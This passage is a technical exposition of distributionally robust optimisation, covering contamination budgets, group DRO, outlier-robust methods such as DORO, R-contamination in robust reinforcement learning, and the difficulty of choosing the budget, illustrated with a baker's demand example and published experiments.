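| Total variation | Worst loss minus lowest loss | 720 | 640 |
| Reverse contamination | Average loss minus lowest loss | 52 | 60 |
| Smooth f-divergence | Standard deviation of the loss, times a constant | 33.1 | 42.4 |
| Wasserstein | Steepest rise in loss per loaf of demand | 8 | 8 |

The extra ten loaves make the baker less sensitive to surges but more sensitive to changes in the proportions of ordinary mornings. The Wasserstein set does not distinguish between the plans. Gotoh and colleagues found the same in their inventory problem for a wide range of order quantities.

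In one simulation, a seller faced low demand most of the time and occasionally very high demand. Minimising the average cost over 100 simulated demands gave an order of 24 units. An f-divergence set raised the order to 44, which reduced the chance of very large costs. A set that only caps how much more common a case can become lowered the order to 18, which made the very high costs even higher. With that second set, a designer worried about surges in demand would have done better to minimise the average cost.

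A modest f-divergence set lowered the seller's sensitivity by about 10 per cent, from 211 to 190, but it also lowered expected profit by 22 per cent, from 13.2 to 10.3. Gotoh and colleagues conclude that no value of ε is inherently correct, because the choice depends on the decision maker and the application.

Set sizes are not comparable across methods either. In an experiment with 30 industry indices, a total variation set of size 0.004 and a density-ratio set of size 0.15 gave portfolios with the same average loss over the worst tenth of months.

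Low sensitivity is not desirable in itself, because sensitivity measures how spread out the losses are. A model that does equally badly on every case has a sensitivity of zero, so sensitivity is useful only alongside the average loss.

### When there is nothing to trade

A model with both the lowest average loss and the lowest worst-case loss is the best choice at every budget. A model can have both if it is flexible enough to fit every training case and the opponent can only reweight those cases. If its loss is zero on every case, its average and worst-case losses are zero under any reweighting.

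In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss among known groups. Their Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds placed on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network can therefore do well on average by recognising the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the network had to identify hair colour, and the rare group was blond men. In MultiNLI, it had to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and words such as "never" were a misleading clue to contradiction.

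Trained to convergence with the usual settings, networks fitted the training data almost perfectly under both ERM and group DRO. Stopping the training early, before the networks could fit every case, had a large effect on accuracy in the worst group of the test data:

| Dataset | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
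| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With early stopping, group DRO was between 0.6 and 2.8 percentage points less accurate on average than ERM. A much stronger penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the two image datasets, but did not help on MultiNLI. Once the network could no longer fit every training example, the objective determined which ones it fitted. On Waterbirds, ERM with the stronger penalty classified only 35.7 per cent of the worst group's training examples correctly, compared with 97.5 per cent for group DRO.

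A model with zero training loss is optimal for both objectives, but many different models can have zero training loss, so group DRO could in principle still lead to a better one. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that in some settings it does not. Their result covers any method that repeatedly reweights the training cases and minimises the weighted loss, provided that the weights converge and every case keeps some weight.

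The simplest version is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training cases. Suppose the one training case has features (1, 2) and outcome 5, and training starts from θ = (0, 0). Every gradient step moves θ in the direction (1, 2), so training ends at θ = (1, 2), which predicts 1 + 4 = 5. The model (5, 0) also fits the case perfectly, but gradient descent never reaches it. Giving the case more weight makes training faster but doesn't change the result. With n linearly independent cases, the steps likewise stay within an n-dimensional space that contains exactly one perfect fit.

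Zhai and colleagues extend this to very wide neural networks with squared loss. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, they show that the weights grow without limit, but the classifier approaches the same separating boundary as under ERM. Penalizing large weights helps only if it noticeably raises the training loss. If the training loss can still fall close to zero, the predictions remain close to those of ERM.

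The proofs assume very long training, and networks in practice are not infinitely wide. These limits matter on Waterbirds, where both fully trained networks classified every training image correctly, yet the one trained with group DRO was 16.9 percentage points more accurate on the worst test group. The two objectives can still differ at that point because a network can classify every case correctly while its losses are above zero.

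Later work has mostly supported the need for regularisation. *Contextures* (2025) restates the theoretical result that reweighting cannot improve on ERM in models with far more parameters than data. *STaR-DRO* (2026) tests a newer reweighting method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. Raising the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the validation loss by 0.016 to 0.068, depending on the group. The comparison varied only the regularisation, so it does not show how much ERM would have gained from the same change.

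Zhai and colleagues suggest other remedies, including more training data, a better pretrained model to start from, and losses that require a larger margin on small groups. They also suggest a loss that shrinks more slowly as the classifier grows more confident, so that the case weights still affect the final boundary.

Their theorem does not apply to every use of a contamination budget. In the bulk-set method of Chen and colleagues, M(θ) also covers cases that never appeared in training. In linear regression, this penalizes large weights, so a model that relies on them to fit every training case still has a high M(θ), and ε can change the result. With the smooth maximum over minibatches, however, ε does not affect the minimum of the objective if the network can reduce the loss on every training case to zero.

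## When the training data are contaminated as well

So far, the training data have all come from P. Real training data also contain errors such as wrong labels, which tend to produce high losses. Protecting against these errors means giving high-loss cases less influence, but a robust objective gives them more.

### One wrong label among a hundred

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on each of 99 training cases and a loss of 20 on one mislabelled case. The average loss is 0.398, and the mislabelled case accounts for half of it. Averaging only the worst 10 per cent of cases gives (20 + 9 × 0.2)/10 = 2.18, of which the mislabelled case accounts for 92 per cent. A forward budget of 0.1 has the same problem if the designer takes M(θ) from the training cases. The worst-case risk is then 2.36, and the mislabelled case again accounts for 92 per cent, so under either objective training mostly goes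 towards fitting a wrong label.

Dropping the 1 per cent of cases with the highest loss solves this and lowers the average to 0.2. But the designer would also drop the same case if its label were correct and it were the only example of a rare kind of customer. The designer cannot tell from the loss alone whether a case is an error or a valid case that the model handles badly.

### What an assumption about P can settle

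Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, trace the conflict to the lack of any assumption about P. In their setting, an opponent can move up to a fraction κ of P's mass anywhere, and the designer sees a sample from the result. The designer wants the smallest set of distributions that contains P with a given confidence. Chan et al. prove that this set combines a total variation allowance for the corruption with a KL allowance for sampling error.

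If P is unrestricted, even this smallest set contains every mixture that puts weight 1−κ on the sample and κ on any single case. The worst-case risk over the set is therefore infinite for unbounded losses. For bounded losses, the objective still tends to emphasise the cases with high losses.

An assumption about P can change this completely. Suppose a baker has an unlimited ledger in which a tenth of the entries are 1,000 and the rest follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. At κ = 0.1, the true share of mornings with demand of 1,000 could be anything from zero to a fifth. But if the baker knows demand is normal with a standard deviation of 10, the only possible mean is 100. The entries of 1,000 use up the whole allowance for corruption, so the other nine tenths must fit the true distribution exactly.

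For a class of one-parameter problems that includes this one, Chan and colleagues prove that the restricted set is never wider than a confidence interval based on Huber's estimator. They conclude that the pessimism of DRO comes from assuming nothing about P, not from the worst-case criterion, but concede that assumptions about P are often hard to justify. If crowds of 1,000 really come to the bakery, the normality assumption is false and leads the baker to treat them as clerical errors.

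### Discard, then guard

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, proposed a method that needs no such model of P. Its name stands for distributional and outlier robust optimisation. They assume that the training data follow (1−κ)P + κ(anything), where κ is below one half, and they want a model that works well for every sizeable group within P. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of n cases and compute their losses.
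2. Drop the κn cases with the highest losses, rounding down.
3. Compute a DRO objective on the rest, such as the average over the worst tenth.
4. Adjust θ slightly to reduce that objective.

To handle contaminated training data, this approach adds a helper to the usual game. The helper first deletes a share κ of the training distribution to minimize the loss, and the opponent then reweights what remains to maximize it. The number of deleted cases is rounded down, so a κ of 0.01 removes nothing from a batch of fewer than 100 cases.

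Zhai and colleagues prove that the exact minimiser of this objective comes close to the best CVaR achievable on clean data. The gap is at most proportional to √κ if the mean squared loss is bounded, and to κ^(3/4) if the mean fourth power of the loss is bounded. No method given only the contaminated data can guarantee a gap smaller by more than a constant factor.

They also bound the average loss of the worst group by the larger of two quantities. One is three times the DORO objective. The other is

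(3/a) × √(κ/(1−κ)) × (bound on the root mean square loss),

where a is the smallest group's share of P. With a = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the multiplier is 3.02. This is hardly informative, since the average loss of such a group can never exceed 3.16 times the root mean square loss. The bound becomes useful only when κ is well below a ninth of the smallest group's share.

Li and colleagues object that these guarantees apply to the exact minimiser and that nothing shows the training algorithm gets near it. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that finding the minimiser is generally difficult for neural networks.

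### Two budgets to misjudge

The designer now has to choose how much to discard as well as how much to guard against. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, of which 970 have a loss of 0.2, 20 valid cases from a rare group have a loss of 3, and 10 mislabelled cases have a loss of 20. The guard is the average over the worst tenth of the cases that remain:

| Share discarded (κ) | Objective | Supplied by mislabelled cases | Supplied by the rare group |
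|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 73% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 1.76 | 57% | 34% |
| 1% | 0.77 | 0% | 79% |
| 2% | 0.49 | 0% | 63% |
| 3% | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |

Wrong labels still dominate training if κ is too small, and the method removes the people it was meant to protect if κ is too large. The designer cannot choose κ by minimizing the training objective, because the objective always falls as κ rises. Even the correct κ works here only because the errors have higher losses than the rare group. If the rare group had losses of 20 and the errors had losses of 3, discarding 1 per cent would remove half of the group and none of the errors.

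The guard can magnify the effect of a mistake in κ. At κ = 0.5 per cent, five mislabelled cases remain. They get about 5 per cent of the weight in an average over the worst tenth, but half of it in an average over the worst hundredth. Averaging over a larger fraction reduces their influence but also protects the rare group less. At κ = 1 per cent, the group gets 20 per cent of the weight in an average over the worst tenth and only 4 per cent in an average over the worst half.

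Discarding only some of the errors helps even less under forward contamination, because one remaining error can determine M(θ). With ε = 0.1 and M(θ) taken from the training cases, discarding half of the errors lowers the worst-case risk only from 2.41 to 2.32, while discarding all of them lowers it to 0.53.

### DORO's experiments

Zhai and colleagues began with COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether someone will reoffend within two years. On the original 5,049 training cases, two DRO methods were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 cases with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. DRO became stable and accurate on the remaining data. When they flipped a fifth of the remaining labels, DRO deteriorated sharply while ERM changed only slightly.

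The label flips are the stronger evidence that errors cause the instability, since the researchers knew exactly which labels were wrong. Some of the 1,000 hard cases that were removed may have been valid, so the result of removing them is less conclusive.

They went on to test DORO on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, with two kinds of guard. One was CVaR and the other an f-divergence set based on the Pearson divergence. The table gives accuracy in the worst group:

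| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Pearson | Pearson with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO scored higher than the matching DRO method every time, but some of the gains are within the experiment's uncertainty. On CelebA, the gain with the Pearson guard was 0.6 percentage points, while the confidence intervals were ±3.2 points for DRO and ±1.8 for DORO. Average accuracy fell from 83.9 per cent with DRO to 82.2 per cent with DORO, compared with 95.0 per cent for ERM.

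DORO is meant to work without group labels, and its training algorithm does not use them. For the comparison, however, the researchers used group labels in the validation data to select the best model and settings. They tried several ways of selecting a model without group labels and found none satisfactory.

CelebA also shows the difficulty of setting two budgets. When DORO guarded the worst 20 per cent, worst-group accuracy was highest with a discard budget of 0.5 per cent (κ = 0.005), which the researchers conjecture is close to the real share of bad records. But the smallest group makes up only about 0.8 per cent of the data, so this budget could remove more than half of it if its members had the highest losses. With κ at 0.01, DORO did best when it guarded the worst 25 per cent, a far larger fraction than the smallest group. One reason may be that a narrower guard would give more weight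 to any bad records that remained.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* later added a similar discarding step to a Bayesian form of DRO. That method averages over possible distributions instead of taking the worst, but its ambiguity aversion still gives outliers too much influence.

### Outliers and small movements together

A single bad record can also defeat Wasserstein DRO. If 1 per cent of the baker's entries read 1,000 instead of 100, the ledger is 0.01 × 900 = 9 loaves away from the true distribution in Wasserstein distance. A radius of 9 covers the error but also allows every morning's demand to shift by 9 loaves.

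Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, therefore measure the distance after allowing a share κ of the mass to change arbitrarily. At κ = 0.01, this distance between the ledger and the true distribution is zero. Their method has two budgets, κ for arbitrary changes and a radius ρ for small movements. It aims for low loss under the clean distribution.

These budgets alone would still let the opponent put a share κ of the mass on an extreme demand, so the method also limits the spread of the clean distribution. It estimates the centre z₀ with a trimmed mean, which ignores the most extreme values of each variable. The opponent may then delete a share κ of the training data, rescale the rest and move it by up to ρ on average, but the mean squared distance from z₀ in the resulting distribution must not exceed σ².

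The worst-case risk is the minimum, over λ₁ and λ₂ of at least zero, of

λ₁σ² + λ₂ρ + CVaR[worst 1−κ] of max over z′ of {loss(θ, z′) − λ₁‖z′ − z₀‖² − λ₂‖z′ − z‖}.

For each training case z, the opponent looks for a more harmful case z′, subject to a penalty of λ₂ per unit of movement and λ₁ per unit of squared distance from the centre. If the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions, the calculation becomes a finite convex problem that standard software can solve.

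The CVaR in this formula deletes the easiest cases. Without small movements or a limit on spread, the formula gives 0.400 for the earlier example of 100 cases at κ = 0.01, slightly more than the ordinary average of 0.398. Protection against outliers comes from the limit on spread. If z₀ is 100 and σ is 20, a demand of 1,000 can have at most 400/900², or 0.05 per cent, of the mass. With a small ρ, the opponent must then use most of the deletion allowance on the bad entries, even though they have the highest losses.

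For losses that change at a limited rate, Nietert and colleagues prove that the learned model's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

L(ρ + √(dκ)),

where L is the steepest rate at which the best model's loss changes and d is the number of variables. They assume that the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction. No method can improve on this rate for all such problems. If the best model's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the variables, k replaces d. The radius must also cover sampling error, which shrinks only like n^(−1/d) in general, so with ten variables, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data.

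In one regression experiment, the researchers corrupted a tenth of the cases by multiplying the features by 8 and the outcome by −64. They chose this corruption because it can make the excess loss of ordinary Wasserstein DRO arbitrarily large. The excess loss stayed low when they set κ to the true share or to twice that share, but the data had no rare valid group that overestimating κ could have led the method to discard.

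If the designer doesn't know the amounts of contamination and movement, upper bounds on them and on σ are enough for a guarantee, though it may be loose. To efficiently match the guarantee that is possible when the amounts are known, the designer needs to know the size of the small movements and either κ or σ, each to within a constant factor.

Li and colleagues consider this method better suited to outliers in the test data. They show that as the radius shrinks to zero, the method approaches a variant of CVaR, which is sensitive to outliers. They also show that the method's worst-case risk can be infinite even when estimating a mean with squared loss. However, the formula they analyse for that example omits the limit on spread that Nietert and colleagues impose. With that limit, the expected squared loss is finite.

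### Cleaning the gradient and penalising the weights

Li and colleagues model training contamination and distribution shift separately. An adversary inspects N clean training cases and replaces a fraction κ of them with arbitrary data. The test distribution is within Wasserstein distance ρ of the clean distribution, with shifts in the features but not the labels. The model reduces to ordinary learning from corrupted data when ρ is zero and to ordinary Wasserstein DRO when κ is zero.

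They consider losses that depend on the features x only through a linear score w·x. The loss must be convex in that score and change by at most ζ for each unit change in it. Absolute loss and logistic loss qualify, but squared loss does not. For common losses of this kind, the worst-case risk equals

A(θ) + ρζ‖w‖.

This avoids the conflict between trimming and up-weighting, because a penalty on large weights protects against shift without giving extra influence to training cases with high losses. The designer only has to keep bad records from distorting A(θ).

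The algorithm keeps a slope for each case, which approximates how fast that case's loss changes with its score. Multiplying each slope by the case's features and averaging the results gives the gradient of A(θ). At each step, the algorithm:

1. Extrapolates the slopes from their last two values.
2. Estimates the gradient with a robust mean, which repeatedly finds the direction in which the contributions vary most and reduces the weight of the most extreme ones.
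3. Updates w using this gradient and the norm penalty.
4. Updates all the slopes, including those of corrupted cases.

A bad record can corrupt its own slope, but it can affect the other cases only through the robust mean. The limit on the slope also explains why the method needs no assumptions about the labels. With absolute loss, even a wildly wrong label can at most reverse the sign of a case's slope. Only extreme features could make the slope much larger, and the robust mean can detect those.

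If the clean features have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the learned model's worst-case risk exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times σζ√κ‖w*‖, where w* is the best weight vector. This error does not grow with the number of features d, although the required sample size grows roughly like d log d/κ. A larger sample does not remove the error, because κ stays the same.

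The guarantee covers small changes to the features, not the new kinds of case that a contamination budget covers. A similar separation may be possible for linear regression with a bulk set, where εM(θ) also acts mainly as a norm penalty. The designer would have to estimate S robustly too, since bad records could enlarge it and strengthen the penalty. Li and colleagues do not prove a guarantee for that combination, and they leave non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, to future work.

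## Contamination at every step of a sequential decision

So far, the baker has made one decision and faced one day's demand. Many decisions come in sequence, and each affects what is possible later. Suppose the baker has a fruit cake that would sell for 1 today, or for 1.5 if it first matures for k days. If something can go wrong on any day of the wait, the plan is exposed to contamination k times instead of once.

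### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, describes such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state s, such as "the cake is three days old", and takes an action a, such as selling or waiting. It then receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ drawn from the distribution P(s′ | s, a). A policy specifies an action for every state and takes the place of the model θ.

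The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away counts for only γ^t times its size. The value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of all rewards when the agent starts in s and follows the best policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ E_P V(s′) ].

### The robust value equation

Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, apply a contamination budget to every step. The next state follows P with probability 1−ε, and otherwise an opponent chooses it. Researchers call this R-contamination, after their symbol R for the budget, which is ε here. The opponent wants the agent's value to be as low as possible, so the one-step formula for the worst-case risk gives

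V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ(1−ε) E_P V(s′) + γε min V ],

where min V is the lowest value of any state.

This minimum is finite even without a bulk set, because the rewards are bounded. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. The equation also has exactly one solution, because changing the values on the right by at most d changes the result by at most γd. Repeated substitution therefore converges to it from any starting guess.

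*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026) explains that, for a related class of sets, the opponent sees the agent's action before choosing how the state changes. The opponent may also choose differently at every step. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang and Hong, 2023) cites an earlier result that, when the policy stays the same over time and the discounted problem has no final step, an opponent who must fix the dynamics in advance can do as much harm as one who can change them at every step.

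### A lower discount factor in disguise

If the opponent may choose any state, the term γε min V is the same for every action, so it cannot change which action is best. To see what remains, let W be the ordinary value function of the same problem with the discount factor γ(1−ε):

W(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ(1−ε) E_P W(s′) ].

Now try V = W + c for some constant c. This solves the robust equation if c = γ(1−ε)c + γε(min W + c), and solving for c gives

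V(s) = W(s) + [γε/(1−γ)] × min W.

V and W differ only by a constant, so the same actions maximise both. The robust policy is therefore the ordinary optimal policy for a discount factor of γ(1−ε).

*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) states this equivalence as a proposition and takes it as a sign of the model's "limited applicability". Its proof omits a factor of γε from the constant, but this omission does not affect the policy. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also notes that the opponent's term does not depend on the policy, and adds that there is always a deterministic optimal policy.

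Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the equivalence in the other direction. Their agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot explore, so its estimate of P may be wrong, and they show that lowering the discount factor guards against such errors. Their opponent must use the same contaminant for every state and action, but this restriction makes no difference because the same worst state does the most harm everywhere. They prove that if ε shrinks roughly like 1/√N as the dataset size N grows, the policy's shortfall from the optimum shrinks at the same rate, provided the data cover the situations that the best policy would encounter.

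One of the two conditions for the equivalence is that the opponent can intervene in every state. If selling the cake ends the problem and a ruined cake costs the baker a fine, only waiting exposes the baker to the fine, so the opponent's term no longer cancels.

The other condition is that the designer can choose any policy. For a fixed policy, the formula for V still holds, with W now the value of that policy, but min W differs between policies. Suppose γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, so that the factor γε/(1−γ) is 4.95. If policy A has a W of 10 from the starting state and 0 from the worst state, its robust value is 10. If policy B has a W of 9 from the starting state and 1 from the worst state, its robust value is 13.95. Ranking the policies by their value under the lower discount factor would therefore put A first, although B has the higher robust value. This conflict does not arise when the designer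 can choose any policy, because one policy then has the highest W in every state. It can arise with a small neural network, which may have to give up performance in one state to improve it in another.

### Spending the budget at every step

In the cake example, if γ = 0.99 and a ruined cake is worth 0, waiting k days is the better choice when 1.5 × [0.99(1−ε)]^k is greater than 1. The effective horizon in the table is 1/(1 − effective discount factor), which roughly measures how many steps ahead the agent looks.

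| Budget per step (ε) | Effective discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Longest wait that pays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 0.989 | 91 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.941 | 17 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 0.891 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 0.792 | 5 | 1 |

A daily budget of 0.05 leaves only a 13 per cent chance that the opponent never intervenes during a 40-day wait. A baker who wants to allow for a 5 per cent chance of intervention over the whole 40 days should use a daily budget of about 0.0013. With that budget, waits of up to 35 days are still worthwhile.

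How much a baker loses by being short-sighted depends on whether the contamination occurs. If the cake takes ten days to mature, a baker with ε = 0.05 sells it at once for 1. Without contamination, waiting would be worth 1.36. If the cake does have a 0.05 probability of being ruined each day, waiting is worth only 0.81.

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) derives the same shortened horizon by assuming a fail state worth 0, which makes the opponent's term zero. It advises keeping the original discount factor when setting constraints and testing the policy in a changed environment. The baker's preference for early money has not changed, so 0.99 is still the right factor for judging the result.

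A larger budget makes the agent more short-sighted but no more cautious about risks that P already contains. Suppose two actions have equal immediate rewards, and the lowest possible state value is 0. One action leads to a state worth 10, while the other leads with equal probability to a state worth 21 or one worth 0. At ε = 0.1, the robust value of the next step is 9 for the safe action and 9.45 for the gamble, and the gamble has the higher value at every budget below 1.

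With a total variation ball, the safe action becomes the better choice. The opponent can remove a tenth of the probability from the best outcome, which lowers the gamble's value to 0.4 × 21 = 8.4, while the safe action's value stays at 9. The opponent's effect now depends on the action, so a lower discount factor no longer gives the same policy. Wang and Zou call the total variation set less conservative than theirs, but they note that it contains their set at the same budget, so its worst case is at least as bad.

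### Learning the robust policy

An agent can learn the robust policy without knowing P. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The robust version by Wang and Zou updates one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1−α)Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ(1−ε)V(s′) + γε min V ].

α is the learning rate and V(s) is the largest table entry for state s. The update uses the observed next state s′ in place of P and takes min V from the table, so training need not simulate the opponent. With 100 states and four actions, the table has 400 entries, while a table of P would need 40,000.

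Wang and Zou prove that the table converges to the correct robust values if the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. They also bound the number of steps needed to bring every entry within an error e. Apart from logarithmic factors, the leading term of the bound is proportional to

1/(μ(1−γ)⁵e²),

where μ is the share of steps that training spends on the rarest combination of state and action. A second term depends on how quickly training forgets its starting state.

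Ordinary Q-learning has a bound of the same order, so robustness worsens the bound by at most a constant factor. But the equivalence suggests that running ordinary Q-learning with the discount factor γ(1−ε) would be more efficient. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, this replaces 1−γ = 0.01 with 0.0595 and makes the leading term about 7,500 times smaller. An equally accurate table of W is just as good for choosing actions, because W and V differ only by a constant.

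In *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zou (2022) adjust the policy's parameters directly instead of learning a table first. Their gradient has one part for the starting states and another, with weight γε/(1−γ), for the state with the worst value. The second part corresponds to the min W term that separated policies A and B. If the policy has a separate probability for every action in every state, the method converges to the best robust policy.

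The worst state can change abruptly as the policy changes, which makes convergence speed hard to analyse. Wang and Zou therefore use a smooth maximum, and prove that the number of steps needed to reach an error of e grows at most like 1/e³, compared with 1/e² for the ordinary method. When the agent must also estimate the values from samples, the bound on the number of samples grows like 1/e⁷, so halving the error multiplies that bound by 128.

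Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026) use the same model in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* and assume that the designer knows ε. They fine-tune BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict the table of action values from a written description of the task, then start robust Q-learning from that prediction. In mazes of various sizes and contamination levels, this reduced the initial error and sped up convergence. The gain is limited because the time in their convergence theorem depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so each halving of that error saves the same number of steps. The designer must also solve many mazes beforehand to train the language model.

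Banerjee and Tsukamoto use conformal prediction to decide when to stop training. They use errors on earlier tasks to compute a bound on the remaining error that holds at every step of training with a chosen probability. The bound requires the new task to be statistically similar to the earlier ones, an assumption separate from the contamination budget.

### What the experiments tested

In their main 2021 experiments, Wang and Zou contaminated the training environment but not the test environment. They used Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses ice with holes in it, and CartPole, in which it balances a pole on a cart. During training, the next state was uniformly random with probability p. Robust Q-learning earned much more reward than ordinary Q-learning overall, and its lead grew with p and ε.

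The theory does not cover this test, because removing the jumps gives some next states zero probability, which forward contamination never allows at a budget below 1. The test dynamics belong to the reverse contamination set instead.

Protection against an opponent may not explain the robust version's lead over ordinary Q-learning either. The random jumps are also the same for every action, so in a task without end states, exact solutions would be optimal for the clean dynamics at a discount factor of γ(1−p) for ordinary Q-learning and γ(1−p)(1−ε) for the robust version. The further reduction has no obvious advantage in a clean test. Both tasks have end states, so the argument is only suggestive, but the lead may come partly from faster or steadier learning at a lower discount factor.

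Another experiment fits the theory better. In Taxi, where the agent collects and delivers passengers, the test environment had a fixed probability of moving the agent to the lowest-value state after each action. Robust Q-learning earned more reward and varied less during training than robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains an opponent alongside the agent.

In 2022, Wang and Zou compared robust and ordinary policy gradients by their worst-case performance on Taxi and on randomly generated MDPs. On a random MDP with 12 states and six actions, the two methods did equally well at ε = 0, and the robust one did much better when ε was positive. Only the robust method optimises worst-case performance, so the result mainly confirms that the algorithm works. An ordinary agent with a discount factor of γ(1−ε) would be a stronger baseline, since in theory it can learn the same policy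 as the robust method.

### Opponents who can reach only nearby states

Hwang and Hong object that the opponent in R-contamination can move the agent from any state to any other in one step. Wind, for example, can push a drone only to a nearby position. Hwang and Hong restrict the opponent to N(s), the set of states that at least one action can reach from s in one step under P. The robust equation then uses the minimum of V over N(s) instead of over all states.

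The opponent's term is still the same for every action in a given state, but it now differs between states. It lowers the value of states with dangerous neighbours, so the agent has a reason to avoid those states. A lower discount factor alone therefore no longer gives the robust policy.

For example, suppose a path along a cliff reaches a goal worth 10 in four steps, while a path further inland takes six. Falling off the cliff is worth 0, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.05. On the inland path, the worst that a confined opponent can do is hold the agent in place for a step. The values at the start of each path are:

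| Opponent | Cliff path | Inland path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.61 | 9.41 |
| May choose any state | 7.82 | 6.92 |
| May choose only nearby states | 7.82 | 9.39 |

The unconfined opponent can throw the agent off the cliff from either path, so taking the longer path away from the edge only gives the opponent more chances. Contamination by this opponent therefore strengthens the preference for the shorter path along the cliff. The longer path is worthwhile only against the confined opponent.

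The restriction assumes that transitions that are impossible in training remain impossible in use. Like a bulk set, it excludes some harmful cases that may occur. If every state can follow every other, the restriction excludes nothing and the two models are the same.

Hwang and Hong learn N(s) by recording which states follow each state during training. They prove a bound on the number of steps of the same order as for ordinary Q-learning, provided that the record includes the worst neighbour. Such a record would take too much memory in large or continuous state spaces, so there they train a second agent to seek high costs. It starts each step from the same state as the first agent, and the update uses the state it reaches in place of the worst neighbour. They report higher rewards than both ordinary methods and unconfined robust methods when the test environment differs from the training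 environment. However, when actions have random results, the second agent may head for the cliff and miss it, and the update then understates the danger.

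## Choosing the budget

The baker cannot learn the true contamination level, ε*, from the ledger, so the baker must set the budget ε using something else, such as records from deployment, a count of past surges, or a view of what protection is worth.

### Why cross-validation picks a budget near zero

Designers usually set numbers like ε by cross-validation. They split the training data into parts, train on all but one part with each candidate ε, and keep the ε with the lowest loss on the parts left out. Those parts also come from P, so the loss on them estimates the average loss A(θ), which a larger budget never improves if training finds the best model. Apart from chance, cross-validation therefore selects ε = 0. For the baker, testing on held-out mornings would favour 110 loaves, however common surges turn out to be.

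With little data, cross-validation may select a positive budget because the penalty on large weights also reduces overfitting. As data accumulate, that benefit fades and the selected ε tends to fall, while ε* stays the same.

Gotoh and colleagues criticise cross-validation and the bootstrap, a related resampling method, because they measure only expected performance and so probably give too little robustness. They also discuss making the ambiguity set large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95 per cent confidence, but object that this level is unrelated to the costs of the decision. Contamination adds a further problem, because a confidence set for P allows for sampling error and so shrinks as the ledger grows, even if the ledger never contains a surge.

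### What deployment data add

Suppose the designer also has cases from the test distribution Q. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest ε for which the forward contamination set contains Q is

1 − (lowest value of the density ratio dQ/dP).

For example, suppose half of all mornings are quiet and half are busy under P, but 45 per cent are quiet and 55 per cent busy under Q. With P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.45, 0.55), the ratios are 0.9 and 1.1, so ε must be at least 0.1. At that level, every contaminated morning is busy. But ε* = 0.2 with R = (0.25, 0.75) fits equally well:

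0.8 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.2 × (0.25, 0.75) = (0.45, 0.55).

Every other ε from 0.1 to 1 also fits. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives the general argument that one can always obtain another valid mixture by reassigning some ordinary cases to the contaminant. Deployment data therefore put a lower limit on ε* but no upper limit below 1.

The lower limit protects against this Q, since the forward set at ε = 0.1 contains it whatever ε* is. It may not be enough if the contaminant changes. For example, if a fifth of next year's mornings are contaminated and all of those are busy, Q becomes (0.4, 0.6), which needs a budget of 0.2.

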